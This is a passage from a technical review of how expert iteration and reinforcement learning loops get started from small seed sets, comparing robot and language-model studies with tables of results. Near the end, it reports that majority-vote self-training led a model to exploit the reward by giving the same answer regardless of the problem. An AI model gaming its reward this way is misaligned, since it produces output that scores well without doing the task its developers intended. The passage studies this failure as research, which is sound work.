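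Reinforcement learning with no new demonstrations still produced successes on ten of these 27 tasks, and four of the ten reached 100%. The other 17 stayed at zero. Fifty failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of almost 6%, and the model made far more attempts during training, by a conservative count about 96,000 per group of roughly ten tasks. That is enough to find successes that occur once in a thousand tries. The model also learned all the tasks in a group together, so progress on one may have helped with another.

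In a parallel run, Kingetsu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 50 demonstrations of each altered task, all generated in the simulator by an automated system. The model then succeeded at least occasionally on all 57 tasks. After the same amount of reinforcement learning, it succeeded at least 80% of the time on each one.

Tasks with low success rates after fine-tuning finished almost as high as those that started with higher rates. Among tasks with moved objects, those that started below 50% finished at 97.0% on average, and those that started at 50% or higher finished at 98.4%. Four of the 57 tasks started between 4% and 8% and finished between 94% and 100%. The 4% figure comes from two successes in 50 attempts, so the true rate could be above or below the 5% mark, but these results are hard to reconcile with the claim that weak starts generally lead to negligible gains.

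Starting above zero did not guarantee success either. In the run without new demonstrations, three tasks that began at 2%, 12% and 20% dropped to zero. Training on several tasks at once can evidently erase a weak skill.

In the same study, starting accuracy varied widely even when the number of demonstrations was fixed. On the original LIBERO tasks, fine-tuning on 50 human demonstrations per task gave a success rate of 97.7%, while fine-tuning on 50 generated ones gave 56.7%. The generated movements were jerkier, but when Kingetsu and colleagues smoothed them on one suite, success rose only from 55.3% to 60.2%. After reinforcement learning, the model with generated demonstrations succeeded 96.0% of the time and the one with human demonstrations 97.4%, so poor demonstrations did little lasting damage as long as they led to some successes.

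How strong the starting model must be also depends on the verifier. In *Trust Your Instincts*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained the one-demonstration models from *SimpleVLA-RL* without any success signal. They calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to its own actions in each attempt, and treated the attempts with the highest averages as examples. The reward for every other attempt was its similarity to those examples.

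| LIBERO suite | One demonstration per task | After training on the model's own signal | After training on true success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 63.6% | 84.0% | 98.2% |
| Object | 54.9% | 74.6% | 98.7% |
| Goal | 59.6% | 83.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 17.3% | 11.0% | 91.7% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline on the long tasks to a starting model too weak to bootstrap. But the same starting model was strong enough when Li and colleagues rewarded true success. A reliable verifier lets the model learn from the 17% of attempts that succeed, while a model without one will often pick a failed attempt as its example. The methods differ in other details, so the verifier may not explain the whole gap, but a seed set that is large enough with a reliable verifier could be too small when the model judges its own attempts.

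### The same seed in different models

Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, measured how much different pretrained models learn from the same number of demonstrations. They used only imitation, so their results are the accuracies from which a loop would have to start. Physical Intelligence develops the $\pi$ models, and Nvidia develops the GR00T models. The demonstration counts are totals across all ten tasks of the Spatial suite.

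| Pretrained model | 25 demonstrations | 50 demonstrations | Full set of 432 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75.0% | about 94% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% | 97–99% |
| $\pi_0$ | 35.8% | 63.0% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% | 97–99% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% | 97–99% |

The five models perform almost equally well with the full set of demonstrations, but with 25, one succeeds on three attempts in four and another on fewer than one in twenty. Comparisons between the two families are rough because their training settings differed. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ are easier to compare, since they have the same architecture and differ mainly in their pretraining. On the suite of longer tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, while $\pi_0$ reached only 49.8% with 100, so better pretraining reduced the number of demonstrations needed by at least a factor of four.

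A few dozen demonstrations can also fail because they come from a different setting than the reinforcement learning. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, collected 20 to 50 demonstrations per task on a real robot and then ran reinforcement learning in a simulator. A model fine-tuned only on the real demonstrations still had close to zero success after more than three million steps of reinforcement learning. When they added 1,000 simulated demonstrations per task to the initial fine-tuning, the model learned efficiently.

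The added demonstrations also showed the model what the simulator looks like, which the real ones could not do because the materials, textures and lighting differed. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a few dozen demonstrations are too few. Shi and colleagues produced all 1,000 added demonstrations with a program that replays and varies the real ones inside the simulator, so a few dozen human recordings contained enough to start the loop once the program had translated them into the setting where the model would practise.

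### How much evidence there is for language models

Direct comparisons of different numbers of demonstrations are weaker for language models. Uesato and colleagues compared two starting points that differed in both the number of demonstrations and how they were used. Jiang and colleagues varied the source of the training examples, and Liu and colleagues varied the number of questions.

*InfoAgent* (2025) describes an agent that answers research questions by searching for documents, and compares reinforcement learning with and without initial fine-tuning on demonstrations. With the fine-tuning, the agent learned to try different queries and repeated itself less as training went on. Without it, the agent made fewer searches and other tool calls. *InfoAgent* argues that current base models mostly lack skills this work needs, such as planning and backtracking, and that good demonstrations are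 therefore indispensable.

The length of the demonstrations mattered too. Models fine-tuned on demonstrations with fewer than ten tool calls made too few calls on complex questions. So a seed set of short, easy examples can teach a model behavior that doesn't suit harder problems, no matter how many examples the set contains.

None of these language-model experiments isolates the effect of going from a few dozen demonstrations to a few thousand. The robot results suggest that this increase can matter a great deal before practice begins and very little afterwards, but a robot arm with a success detector differs quite a bit from a model that writes proofs. A robot can often correct a clumsy movement and still complete its task, whereas a proof attempt fails if one step is wrong.

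### Loops that began with one problem or none

Some language models have improved without demonstrations. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) supplied neither worked solutions nor a problem pool. (This Zhao is not the lead author of *Echo Chamber*.) Their only seed was a one-line program that returns its input, and they note that the loop can start without even that. The model writes its own problems, and a Python interpreter checks them and supplies the answers.

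Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds one. The model may have to do any of three things:

- predict the output, 7, from the program and the input 3
- find an input that makes the program return 7
- write the program, given a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 5

The interpreter runs every proposed program and rejects it if it crashes, uses certain unsafe packages or gives different results on two runs. The model then attempts the valid problems, and reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

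The model also earns a reward for writing useful problems. If $\bar r$ is the share of its own attempts that solve a problem, the reward for having written it is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1, \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A problem that the model solves in one of eight attempts gets a reward of 0.875, one that it solves in seven of eight gets 0.125, and one that it never solves gets 0. Training therefore favours hard problems that the model can still sometimes solve. In the notation used for the other loops, D is 0 and N grows throughout training.

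Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on standard benchmarks written by people, three for programming and six for mathematics:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Gain in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 10.2 points |
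| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 13.2 points |

All four models began with the same trivial program, but the largest gain was four times the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% overall, compared with 48.6% for the best comparison model. That model had trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, but it started from a different version of Qwen. Some of the mathematics tests are very small, so the 7-billion-parameter model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on the 2024 AIME amounts to four more problems out of 30.

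The mathematics gains are striking because the model practised only on programs. Their size suggests that the pretrained model already had much of this ability, though it may also have learned a good deal of new mathematics from the practice. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved by 10.9 points to 38.4%, close to the 37.0% scored by its developers' instruction-tuned version, which was trained quite differently.

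*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) ran the loop on one problem with a known answer, so D was 0 and N was 1. The model's reasoning improved substantially and could match the results of RLVR with thousands of problems. The model kept improving on other problems after it had mastered the training problem, and it also improved in other subjects.

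This result is only weak evidence that expert iteration could start from one problem without memorizing it, because RLVR keeps drawing new attempts at the problem and learns from the wrong ones too, whereas expert iteration would train repeatedly on correct solutions alone. The result also provides no evidence about starting from one demonstration, since the "one example" contained no worked solution.

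### Calling up a skill or teaching one

The one-example study explains its result by proposing that the ability to reason is "already buried in the base model". More generally, a small seed might work when it calls up a skill the model has from pretraining, and fail when it has to teach a new one. Calling up a skill means making the model more likely to take a suitable approach it can already carry out, while teaching one means enabling it to carry out steps it previously got wrong.

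The differences between models fit this explanation well. Across models, the same 25 robot demonstrations gave success rates from 4.5% to 75%, and the same one-line program led to gains of 3 to 13 points. Li and colleagues' robot model went from 0% to 48.9% with one demonstration per task. It had probably learned much of how to recognize objects, follow instructions and grasp in pretraining, since a single recording could hardly have taught it these skills. The demonstrations probably showed it how to apply them in an unfamiliar simulator. Amit and colleagues' small transformer, which had no pretraining, still often failed to give a valid proof after about a million demonstrations without intermediate steps.

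The explanation can fit any result after the fact, because whether the model already had the skill is inferred from whether the small seed worked. Researchers therefore need to measure the skill before they add the demonstrations. They could sample many attempts and look for rare successes, but 50 attempts would not be enough, because Kingetsu and colleagues' model learned ten tasks from an apparent success rate of zero. They could also compare real demonstrations with ones that have the right format but show a different skill. If both kinds start the loop equally well, the model cannot have learned much of the skill from the real ones.

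In the loop, GPT-J learned to add two-digit numbers from its successes on easier sums. This case does not fit either description, because the demonstrations neither elicited the skill nor taught it. A small seed can therefore lead to a skill that it could not have taught directly, if the pool contains problems at every level of difficulty in between and each level prepares the model for the next.

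GPT-J started at 3.1% on GSM8K, higher than on two-digit sums, but finished at only about 10% because GSM8K's problems don't build on one another as steadily as sums do. They are word problems that take two to eight steps of calculation and cover many kinds of situations, so solving one helps less with the next than mastering two-digit sums helps with three-digit ones.

Work on reasoning habits blurs the distinction further. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examined why some models improve much more than others under reinforcement learning. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The study looked for four habits:

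- checking intermediate results
- going back after a dead end
- setting subgoals
- working backwards from the target

A small amount of fine-tuning on examples of these habits enabled large gains, even in models that had lacked them. After training on text curated to teach the same habits, Llama later improved about as much as Qwen. On Countdown, the habits that mattered most were checking and backtracking.

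These models may have already had the habits but rarely used them, or the examples may have taught them something new. A habit such as checking a result is also unusually easy to teach, because it looks similar in every problem. A few dozen examples can show it completely, but they could cover only a fraction of the commands in an unfamiliar programming language. The number of seed examples needed would then depend on how much they must teach, as well as on whether the skill appeared in the model's earlier training.

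A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it will do with a small set of seed examples. Nvidia reports that GR00T N1.6 performs better than N1.5 without task-specific training, yet N1.6 learned less from small numbers of demonstrations on three of the four LIBERO suites. On the Spatial suite, it did worse with 50 demonstrations than N1.5 did with 25. To find out whether a few dozen examples are enough to start expert iteration, developers have to fine-tune or prompt their particular model with them and measure how often it succeeds.

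## Ways to start the loop when the seed is too small

If a model still solves almost nothing after a few dozen demonstrations, developers can write more demonstrations, add easier problems, show the model the answers while it works, or have a stronger model write the first solutions. All of these make correct attempts more common, but each requires resources from outside the loop.

### Easier problems in the pool

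When the model solves none of the target problems, easier problems supply accepted examples. Prakash and Buvanesh tested this remedy in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, using a puzzle about star-shaped graphs. The model receives a list of pairs of connected nodes and must write out the path from the centre of the star to the node at the end of a given branch. The target graphs have ten branches of length ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, never solved one. It would have succeeded a tenth of the time by choosing a branch at random and copying it out correctly, so it must also have had trouble following a branch without mistakes.

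Plain reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward learned nothing from this start, as expected. Three methods meant for sparse rewards also stayed at zero:

- VinePPO tries to work out which steps of an attempt helped, a problem known as credit assignment. It samples continuations from just before and just after each step, and credits the step with the change in their success rate. No continuation succeeded, so no step earned any credit.
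- Progress Rewards gives a dense reward, meaning one for each step, but a second model called the prover writes the continuations. The standard prover never succeeded either. Prakash and Buvanesh then tried two stronger provers, which solved about 65% and 85% of the target graphs. At least half of the steps now earned a nonzero reward, but the trained model still solved nothing, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.
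- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages diverse attempts by aiming for at least one correct answer in a group. When nearly every attempt fails, its formula penalizes failures so heavily that the model's output breaks down. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented the breakdown but produced no correct answers.

Prakash and Buvanesh believe the stronger provers failed because they behaved too differently from the model being trained. In any case, a developer with a prover that solves 65% of the problems could simply train on its solutions.

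All the methods solved a small version with three branches of length three, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failures. The diversity method also failed on graphs with five branches of length five, which plain reinforcement learning could solve.

Prakash and Buvanesh then left the plain algorithm unchanged and mixed easier graphs into the training set in equal proportions:

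| Easier graphs added | What the model learned to do | Target graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of length five | Search in a way that also works on larger graphs | Solved, about 85% accuracy |
| Two branches of length five | Explore two branches, then answer | Not solved |
| Five branches of length two | Look up the answer in the list, without backtracking | Not solved |
| All three sets | Solve every kind of graph in the mixture | Solved |

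An easier problem helps only if solving it requires the same procedure as the target. The graphs with five branches of length five met this condition, and a model trained on them alone solved about 65% of the target graphs. For most tasks, developers cannot tell in advance which easier problems will help with the target, so Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty. Some sampling is then wasted on problems that don't help.

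This evidence comes from reinforcement learning on one artificial task with one small model. But the easier problems should help expert iteration in the same way, by giving it something to train on.

In *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, Polu, Han and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in expert iteration itself. Their 774-million-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. They combined well-known theorems, such as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, to generate 5,600 inequalities without proofs, with 800 at each depth of combination from 0 to 6. They supplied proofs for only 100 further inequalities, all at depth 1.

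Expert iteration eventually proved only six of the 800 inequalities at depth 6, but nobody had supplied a proof of that difficulty. When Polu and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model without retraining it, they obtained no proofs at that depth. Training on easier proofs had enabled the model to solve a few of the hardest problems.

They also wrote 327 textbook and competition problems in Lean, again without proofs, and added them to the pool. The model eventually proved 100 of them. On miniF2F, a separate test of competition problems, single-attempt success rose from 25.9% to 29.6% with the full pool, compared with 27.2% when the loop used only theorems from mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. The full pool also meant about a third more attempts per round, so the added problems may not account for all of the extra improvement.

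Stating a problem in Lean takes much less work than proving it, so writing statements is an easy way for people to help. The rest of the system needed far more data and computing, though. The starting model had already trained on human proofs from mathlib, whose training portion alone has about 25,000 theorems. Each attempt could try up to 4,096 proof steps, and a full run took about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100 processor. The experiment shows how a varied pool of problems extends a working loop, but not that 100 proofs could start one from nothing.

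A simpler approach is to order problems by length. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model to add numbers written with the last digit first. They first trained it on 2 million correctly answered sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, and the researchers added its answers to the training set. The model eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

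No verifier checked those answers, so this was not expert iteration as defined here. It worked because a model that has mastered 16-digit sums can already answer most 17-digit ones. On multiplication and maze puzzles, wrong answers accumulated over rounds until Lee and colleagues filtered the answers by length and majority vote. With a reliable verifier, the steps between difficulty levels could probably be larger, since a 5% success rate at the next level would still yield correct examples.

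Going from 16 to 100 digits took 84 rounds and about 4.2 million sums that the model answered itself, on top of the 2 million supplied at the start. Lengthening the sums by one digit per round removed the need for outside answers to the longer ones, but the loop still needed a very large seed. Starting from a pretrained model sped up progress on several tasks, so a language model would probably need fewer examples.

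### Curricula based on the model's own results

In these experiments, the researchers chose the difficulty of the problems. An automatic curriculum instead selects the model's next problems based on its successes and failures. Rajaraman and colleagues, whose definition of coverage appeared earlier, prove how much this can save.

One method uses boosting, a standard way of combining several mediocre predictors into an accurate one. It trains one model to moderate accuracy and uses the verifier to find the problems that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model with more weight on those problems, then a third, and so on. The models vote on each answer.

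If a teacher writes the demonstrations, the number needed falls from about $d/\varepsilon$ to about $d$, ignoring logarithmic factors. As before, $d$ measures how varied the candidate models are, and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate the developers will accept. With $d = 4$ and an error rate of 1%, the number falls from roughly 400 to roughly 4, although the logarithmic factors could make both numbers much larger. The method still needs about $d/\varepsilon$ problems whose answers a verifier can check. The result suggests that a team able to write only 40 demonstrations should write them for problems the model gets wrong instead of choosing problems at random.

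The saving is different when the model has to find its own solutions. If $C$ is its coverage parameter, the number of attempts falls from about

$$\frac{dC}{\varepsilon} \quad \text{to} \quad dC + \frac{d}{\varepsilon}.$$

With $C = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is a drop from $10{,}000d$ to $200d$. The method makes a working loop more efficient, but it does not start a stalled one, because it stops sampling on problems for which the model has no realistic chance of producing a correct solution.

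A sequel, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), removes this limitation for tasks that split into short blocks. It studies problems in which the model applies the same unknown rule $T$ times. At each step, the rule takes the current state and the next input and returns a new state. For example, if the rule keeps the last digit of a running total, state 7 and input 5 give state 2.

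Suppose the starting model can solve blocks of $B$ steps, with coverage parameter $C_B$. If it has to get every block right in a single attempt, its chance of solving the whole problem may be as low as

$$\left(\frac{1}{C_B}\right)^{T/B}.$$

A model that solves a ten-step block one time in ten would then solve a hundred-step problem about once in ten billion attempts. The method avoids this by working through the blocks separately:

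1. The model makes repeated attempts at the first block until the verifier confirms one of its guesses for the state at the end.
2. That state becomes the starting point of the second block, and the model continues in this way to the end of the problem.
3. Each block is now a short problem with a known answer. The model samples solutions to the blocks, and training uses those that reach the right state.
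4. Boosting makes the model accurate enough on single blocks that it can chain them together.

In the example, 66 attempts at each of the ten blocks, or 660 in all, would find every end state with about 99% probability. The fourth step matters because errors add up along the chain. To keep the error on ten blocks below 25%, the model's error rate on each block must be no more than about 2.5%. Further boosting then reduces the error on the whole problem.

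Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of calls to the verifier is at most about

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon} + \frac{T}{B}\,d\,C_{\text{ans}} + d\,C_{\text{seq}}.$$

Here $1/C_{\text{ans}}$ is the guaranteed chance of reaching the right state at the end of a block, and $1/C_{\text{seq}}$ is the chance of getting every step within the block right. The first term would remain even if the starting model had perfect coverage. The other two depend on how well it solves a single block, and neither grows exponentially with the number of blocks.

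Much of the help comes from the verifier, which gives feedback before the solution is complete, whereas an ordinary answer key would confirm only the final state. The task also has to split into blocks that can each be solved as a complete problem from the current state alone. Adding a column of digits splits this way, but many word problems do not. Rajaraman and colleagues also assume that models give a fixed answer and cannot look back over the full history, which they acknowledge are strong simplifications for language models.

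### Hints and worked examples during practice

A model that cannot solve a problem may still be able to write a solution if it is given the answer. Zelikman and colleagues add a step to the loop, called rationalization, that uses this to get training examples from problems the model has failed. They show the model the correct answer and ask for the reasoning that leads to it. If the reasoning reaches that answer, they add it to the training set without the hint, as if the model had solved the problem unaided.

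One example in "STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" is the question of where you put your grapes just before checking out. When the option "grocery cart" is marked as correct, the model only has to explain that choice. The hint therefore lets the model train on harder problems that would otherwise contribute nothing.

One round with rationalization raised GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit addition from under 1% to 32%. The model also improved on numbers of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. On GSM8K, rationalization added only 0.6 percentage points to the final accuracy. That is about eight more correct answers on the whole test, which could easily be chance.

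The difference probably depends on how much of the working can be inferred from the answer. To add 624 and 259, the model writes the last digit, 3, then 83, then 883. The answer contains all these digits, so the model only has to work out the carries. In a word problem, the model can infer little from the final number about which quantities to combine or in what order.

Hints also weaken the verifier. A model that has been shown the answer will usually give it even when its reasoning is bad, so the answer check filters out almost nothing. If the model reasons correctly in 60% of its hinted attempts, about 40% of the accepted examples are false positives. Rationalization is safer when something can also check the steps, as in column addition.

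Developers can instead show the model worked solutions to other problems and gradually withdraw them. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) did this with only 20 solved examples per task. At the start of training, half of the prompts included two of these examples. That share fell steadily to zero, so the model had to learn to solve problems without them.

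They tested the method on five kinds of generated puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives success rates with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar reinforcement learning algorithm:

| Task | Before training | GRPO alone | GRPO with examples | RLOO alone | RLOO with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 1.3% | 53.3% | 75.7% | 20.3% | 67.3% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 4.3% | 48.0% | 60.7% | 23.0% | 66.0% |
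| Spelling words backwards | 4.3% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 63.7% | 89.7% |
| Inferring a rule for rows of numbers | 4.7% | 26.0% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Transforming grids of numbers | 1.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 8.7% | 1.7% |

The largest gains are far beyond chance, but two of the tasks got worse under RLOO. These results show that examples can speed up a weak start. They don't show that examples can overcome the zero-reward barrier, because all five starting rates were above zero.

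A harder test used Q, a programming language for financial databases that has little public code. Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Q text solved none of the test problems without examples in its prompt and 0.4% with them. Reinforcement learning alone raised its success rate to 5.0%. When Agashe and colleagues also drew examples from a bank of 50 correct programs, matching them to each problem's topic, the rate reached 26.3%.

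Fifty programs count as a few dozen examples, and they made a large difference here. But the model also had 542 training problems, earlier training on Q, and partial credit for passing some of the tests. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning in the 20 puzzle examples.

Putting examples in more of the prompts did not always improve results. On the task with rows of numbers, the final success rate was 31% when half the prompts had examples at the start, compared with 23% when all of them did and 26% when none did. These differences are modest for a test of 100 problems, but they fit the concern that a model may come to rely on the examples.

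### A stronger teacher

The most direct remedy is to let a better model write the first solutions. *Explicit Knowledge Transfer for Weakly-Supervised Code Generation* (Azerbayev, Ni et al., 2022) compared this with expert iteration on GSM8K, where the model had to solve each word problem by writing a short Python program.

The student model was GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters. For expert iteration, it made 100 attempts at each of about 7,000 training problems, with a few example programs in its prompt. The first round produced 43 correct programs. After training on them, the model found no new ones, so the loop stopped. The final model solved no test problems even with 100 attempts at each, although the original model had solved 2.0% with the example programs in its prompt.

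Azerbayev and colleagues conclude that 43 examples were too few for the model to generalize, but their training settings may also have contributed to the failure. Each round made four passes over the 43 programs in batches of 32. That is at most eight weight updates, which may have changed the model very little. After the loop stopped, they trained for another 140 passes, enough to encourage memorization.

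With a teacher, the student itself no longer had to find any correct programs. The teacher made 100 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers kept one correct program for every problem it solved:

| Teacher | Training problems solved by the teacher | Student pass@1 | Student pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (expert iteration) | — | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | 19.5% | 1.1% | 8.7% |
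| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 39.7% | 1.8% | 12.4% |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming model | 93.0% | about 18% | 32.9% |

The teacher model does not have to be reliable. GPT-J solved only 0.8% of test problems with one attempt, fewer than the student it trained did. But sampling it 100 times per problem and keeping only the correct solutions produced nearly 2,800 training examples. The student's pass@100 was still well below GPT-J's 30.6%.

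Knowledge distillation, which trains the student to copy the teacher's exact probabilities, worked less well than fine-tuning on the teacher's correct programs. With GPT-J as the teacher, distillation gave a pass@100 of 3.7%. Azerbayev and colleagues suggest that GPT-J assigned low probability to many of the correct programs. A student that copies those probabilities also learns to assign the programs low probability, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes them more probable.

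A teacher model gets the loop started by supplying solutions in place of the student. The student's gains then come from another model, so they are not self-improvement. The student could go on to run expert iteration by itself, and gains in those later rounds would count as bootstrapping, but Azerbayev and colleagues did not test this. A team whose model is already the best available at a task has no stronger model to use as a teacher.

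### What each remedy presupposes

| Remedy | What it supplies | What the developers must already have |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | Early accepted examples | Problems that use the same procedure as the target, some of which the model can solve |
| Short blocks | Frequent successes on parts of a solution | A task that splits into independent parts, and a way to check each part |
| Answer hints | Solutions to problems the model failed | Answers that reveal enough about the working |
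| Worked examples that fade out | A higher success rate early in training | Good demonstrations that the model can learn from |
| A stronger teacher | Many correct solutions at once | A model that can already solve some of the problems |

The remedy that takes the least work often depends on the verifier. An answer key already contains the hints needed for rationalization. A proof checker provides no answers to use as hints, but it can check proofs of any new statement the developers write, so easier problems are the natural choice. When a program generates the problems, as with sums and graphs, making easier ones takes almost no extra work.

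Hints and teachers add solutions but no new problems, so a team with only 40 problems would also need more problems, which could be unsolved.

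## What this means for self-improving language models

A model that writes its own practice problems and judges its own answers never runs short of problems and needs no answer key. Yang and colleagues describe a future in which people only start such a system, which then keeps improving itself. So far, there is better evidence for having models write problems than for having them judge answers. Self-written problems can help when an outside tool checks the answers. Models that judge their own answers usually gain less, stall within a few rounds and sometimes get worse.

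### Loops that write their own problems

Schröder's model trained on self-written programs that it had got wrong, with the true output supplied by an interpreter for Lua, a small programming language. Each round trained the original model on all the records collected so far. Accuracy on the fresh exam rose with the number of records, both over these rounds and when the original model wrote all the programs and trained only once:

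| Records | Repeated rounds | One round of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 300 | 8.7% | not tested |
| 900 | 13.8% | 12.4% |
| 2,100 | 16.7% | 14.6% |

The first 300 records added almost nothing. After that round, the models got about 4% of the programs the original had missed right, but they got 37% of those it had answered correctly wrong. The gains and losses nearly cancelled because the original had missed eleven times as many programs as it got right. The first round may have helped so little because it had few records, but it also made only 75 weight updates, compared with 225 and 525 in the later rounds.

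With 2,100 records, one round did nearly as well as three. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points, and the three rounds used 57% more training steps. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the amount of checked data, regardless of which version of the model wrote the programs.

The interpreter also removes the obstacle that stops expert iteration with a weak model. It supplies the correct output even for programs the model never predicts correctly, so the model can train on them without succeeding first. In earlier trials, Schröder rewarded the model's own successful attempts instead, and scores on the original exam of 889 programs barely changed. In one series, each run gained two to four correct answers in the first round. Schröder considers these trials too narrow to establish what a model can learn through reinforcement learning.

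Few tasks come with a tool that supplies the answer. A proof checker can check proofs but not write them, so a model that proposes new theorems still has to prove some of them itself. In Absolute Zero, an interpreter likewise checks the problems the model writes, but the model learns from its own attempts to solve them. Schröder's approach also showed no gain on software repository tasks or with a 27-billion-parameter agent.

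*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes a study that identifies two conditions for self-play to keep working. Something must control which data enter the training set, and the reward must be grounded in reality. If either condition fails, self-play is expected to collapse.

### Loops without an outside verifier

A model can improve by judging its own answers only if its judgments favour correct answers over wrong ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap. If $J(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$, and $f[w]$ is the distribution of its answers after it has filtered them, then

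$$\text{gap}(f) = J(f[w]) - J(f).$$

Suppose three of five answers are correct, so accuracy is 60%. If the model accepts three answers and two are correct, accuracy among the accepted answers is 66.7%, and the gap between the two accuracies is 6.7 points. A perfect verifier would raise that accuracy to 100% on every problem with at least one correct attempt. Training on the accepted answers improves the model's accuracy by at least the gap minus whatever the model loses by imitating them imperfectly.

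Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem from several families of pretrained models. On mathematics, the weakest models had a zero or negative gap with nearly every judging method, even though they solved some of the problems. With a reliable judging method, the relative gap (the gap divided by the remaining room for improvement) grew steadily with pretraining compute.

The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point at every model size, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. On small sudoku puzzles, Qwen-2 models with up to 7 billion parameters had a gap of about zero. The 72-billion-parameter version solved only 8.8% of the puzzles, but filtering its answers added 17 points. Checking a completed sudoku is easy in principle, but the smaller models evidently couldn't do it reliably.

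Repeating the process did not help for long. On GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate in models of different sizes. Pass@k rose for small $k$ but fell for large $k$, so the models became more reliable but solved fewer problems when given many attempts.

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby et al., 2026) compared self-judging with true answers on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver must work out who always tells the truth and who always lies. The model generated several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer repeatedly. Training then made the answers it had judged correct more probable relative to those it had judged wrong. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

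| Gemma 3 model | Before training | After training on its own judgments | After training on true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

The 1-billion-parameter model barely improved. Its best result from four levels of strictness was 8.4%, and the other three levels made it worse. Poor judgment was only part of the problem, because the model gained less than five points even with true answers. The largest model reached 52.8% when it also revised its answers using its own feedback, almost as high as with true answers.

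The middle model's accuracy was 40.7% after the first self-judged round. Two more rounds of self-judging raised it to 44.1%, while a single round with true answers instead raised it to 53.2%. A limited supply of correct answers can therefore improve accuracy more than several extra rounds of self-judging.

### Collapse under majority vote

A model can treat its most common answer to a problem as correct instead of judging each answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model this way, using reinforcement learning and 32 attempts per problem. The model's peak accuracy on held-out competition problems was about twice its accuracy before training. With two of the three training sets, that peak matched the best results from training on true answers.

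On the third set, which had about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The reward kept rising because it measured agreement with the majority vote, and the model had learned to end its responses with the same answer, almost regardless of the problem.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping early, based on a small validation set with true answers. A few dozen solved problems are too few to start a loop, but they may work well as this validation set. Forty problems would easily show a fall from 40% accuracy to almost nothing, though they could not reliably show a drop of a few points.

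Small training sets are safer here. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that small sets prevented collapse even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites runs that were stable with up to 128 problems but in which the model consistently learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. It explains that a habit such as preferring one answer earns reward on every problem at once, while a skill specific to one problem earns reward only there, so adding problems strengthens the shared habit. However, a model that avoids collapse can still fail to bootstrap, because it can settle on stable answers to 40 problems without learning anything that helps with others.

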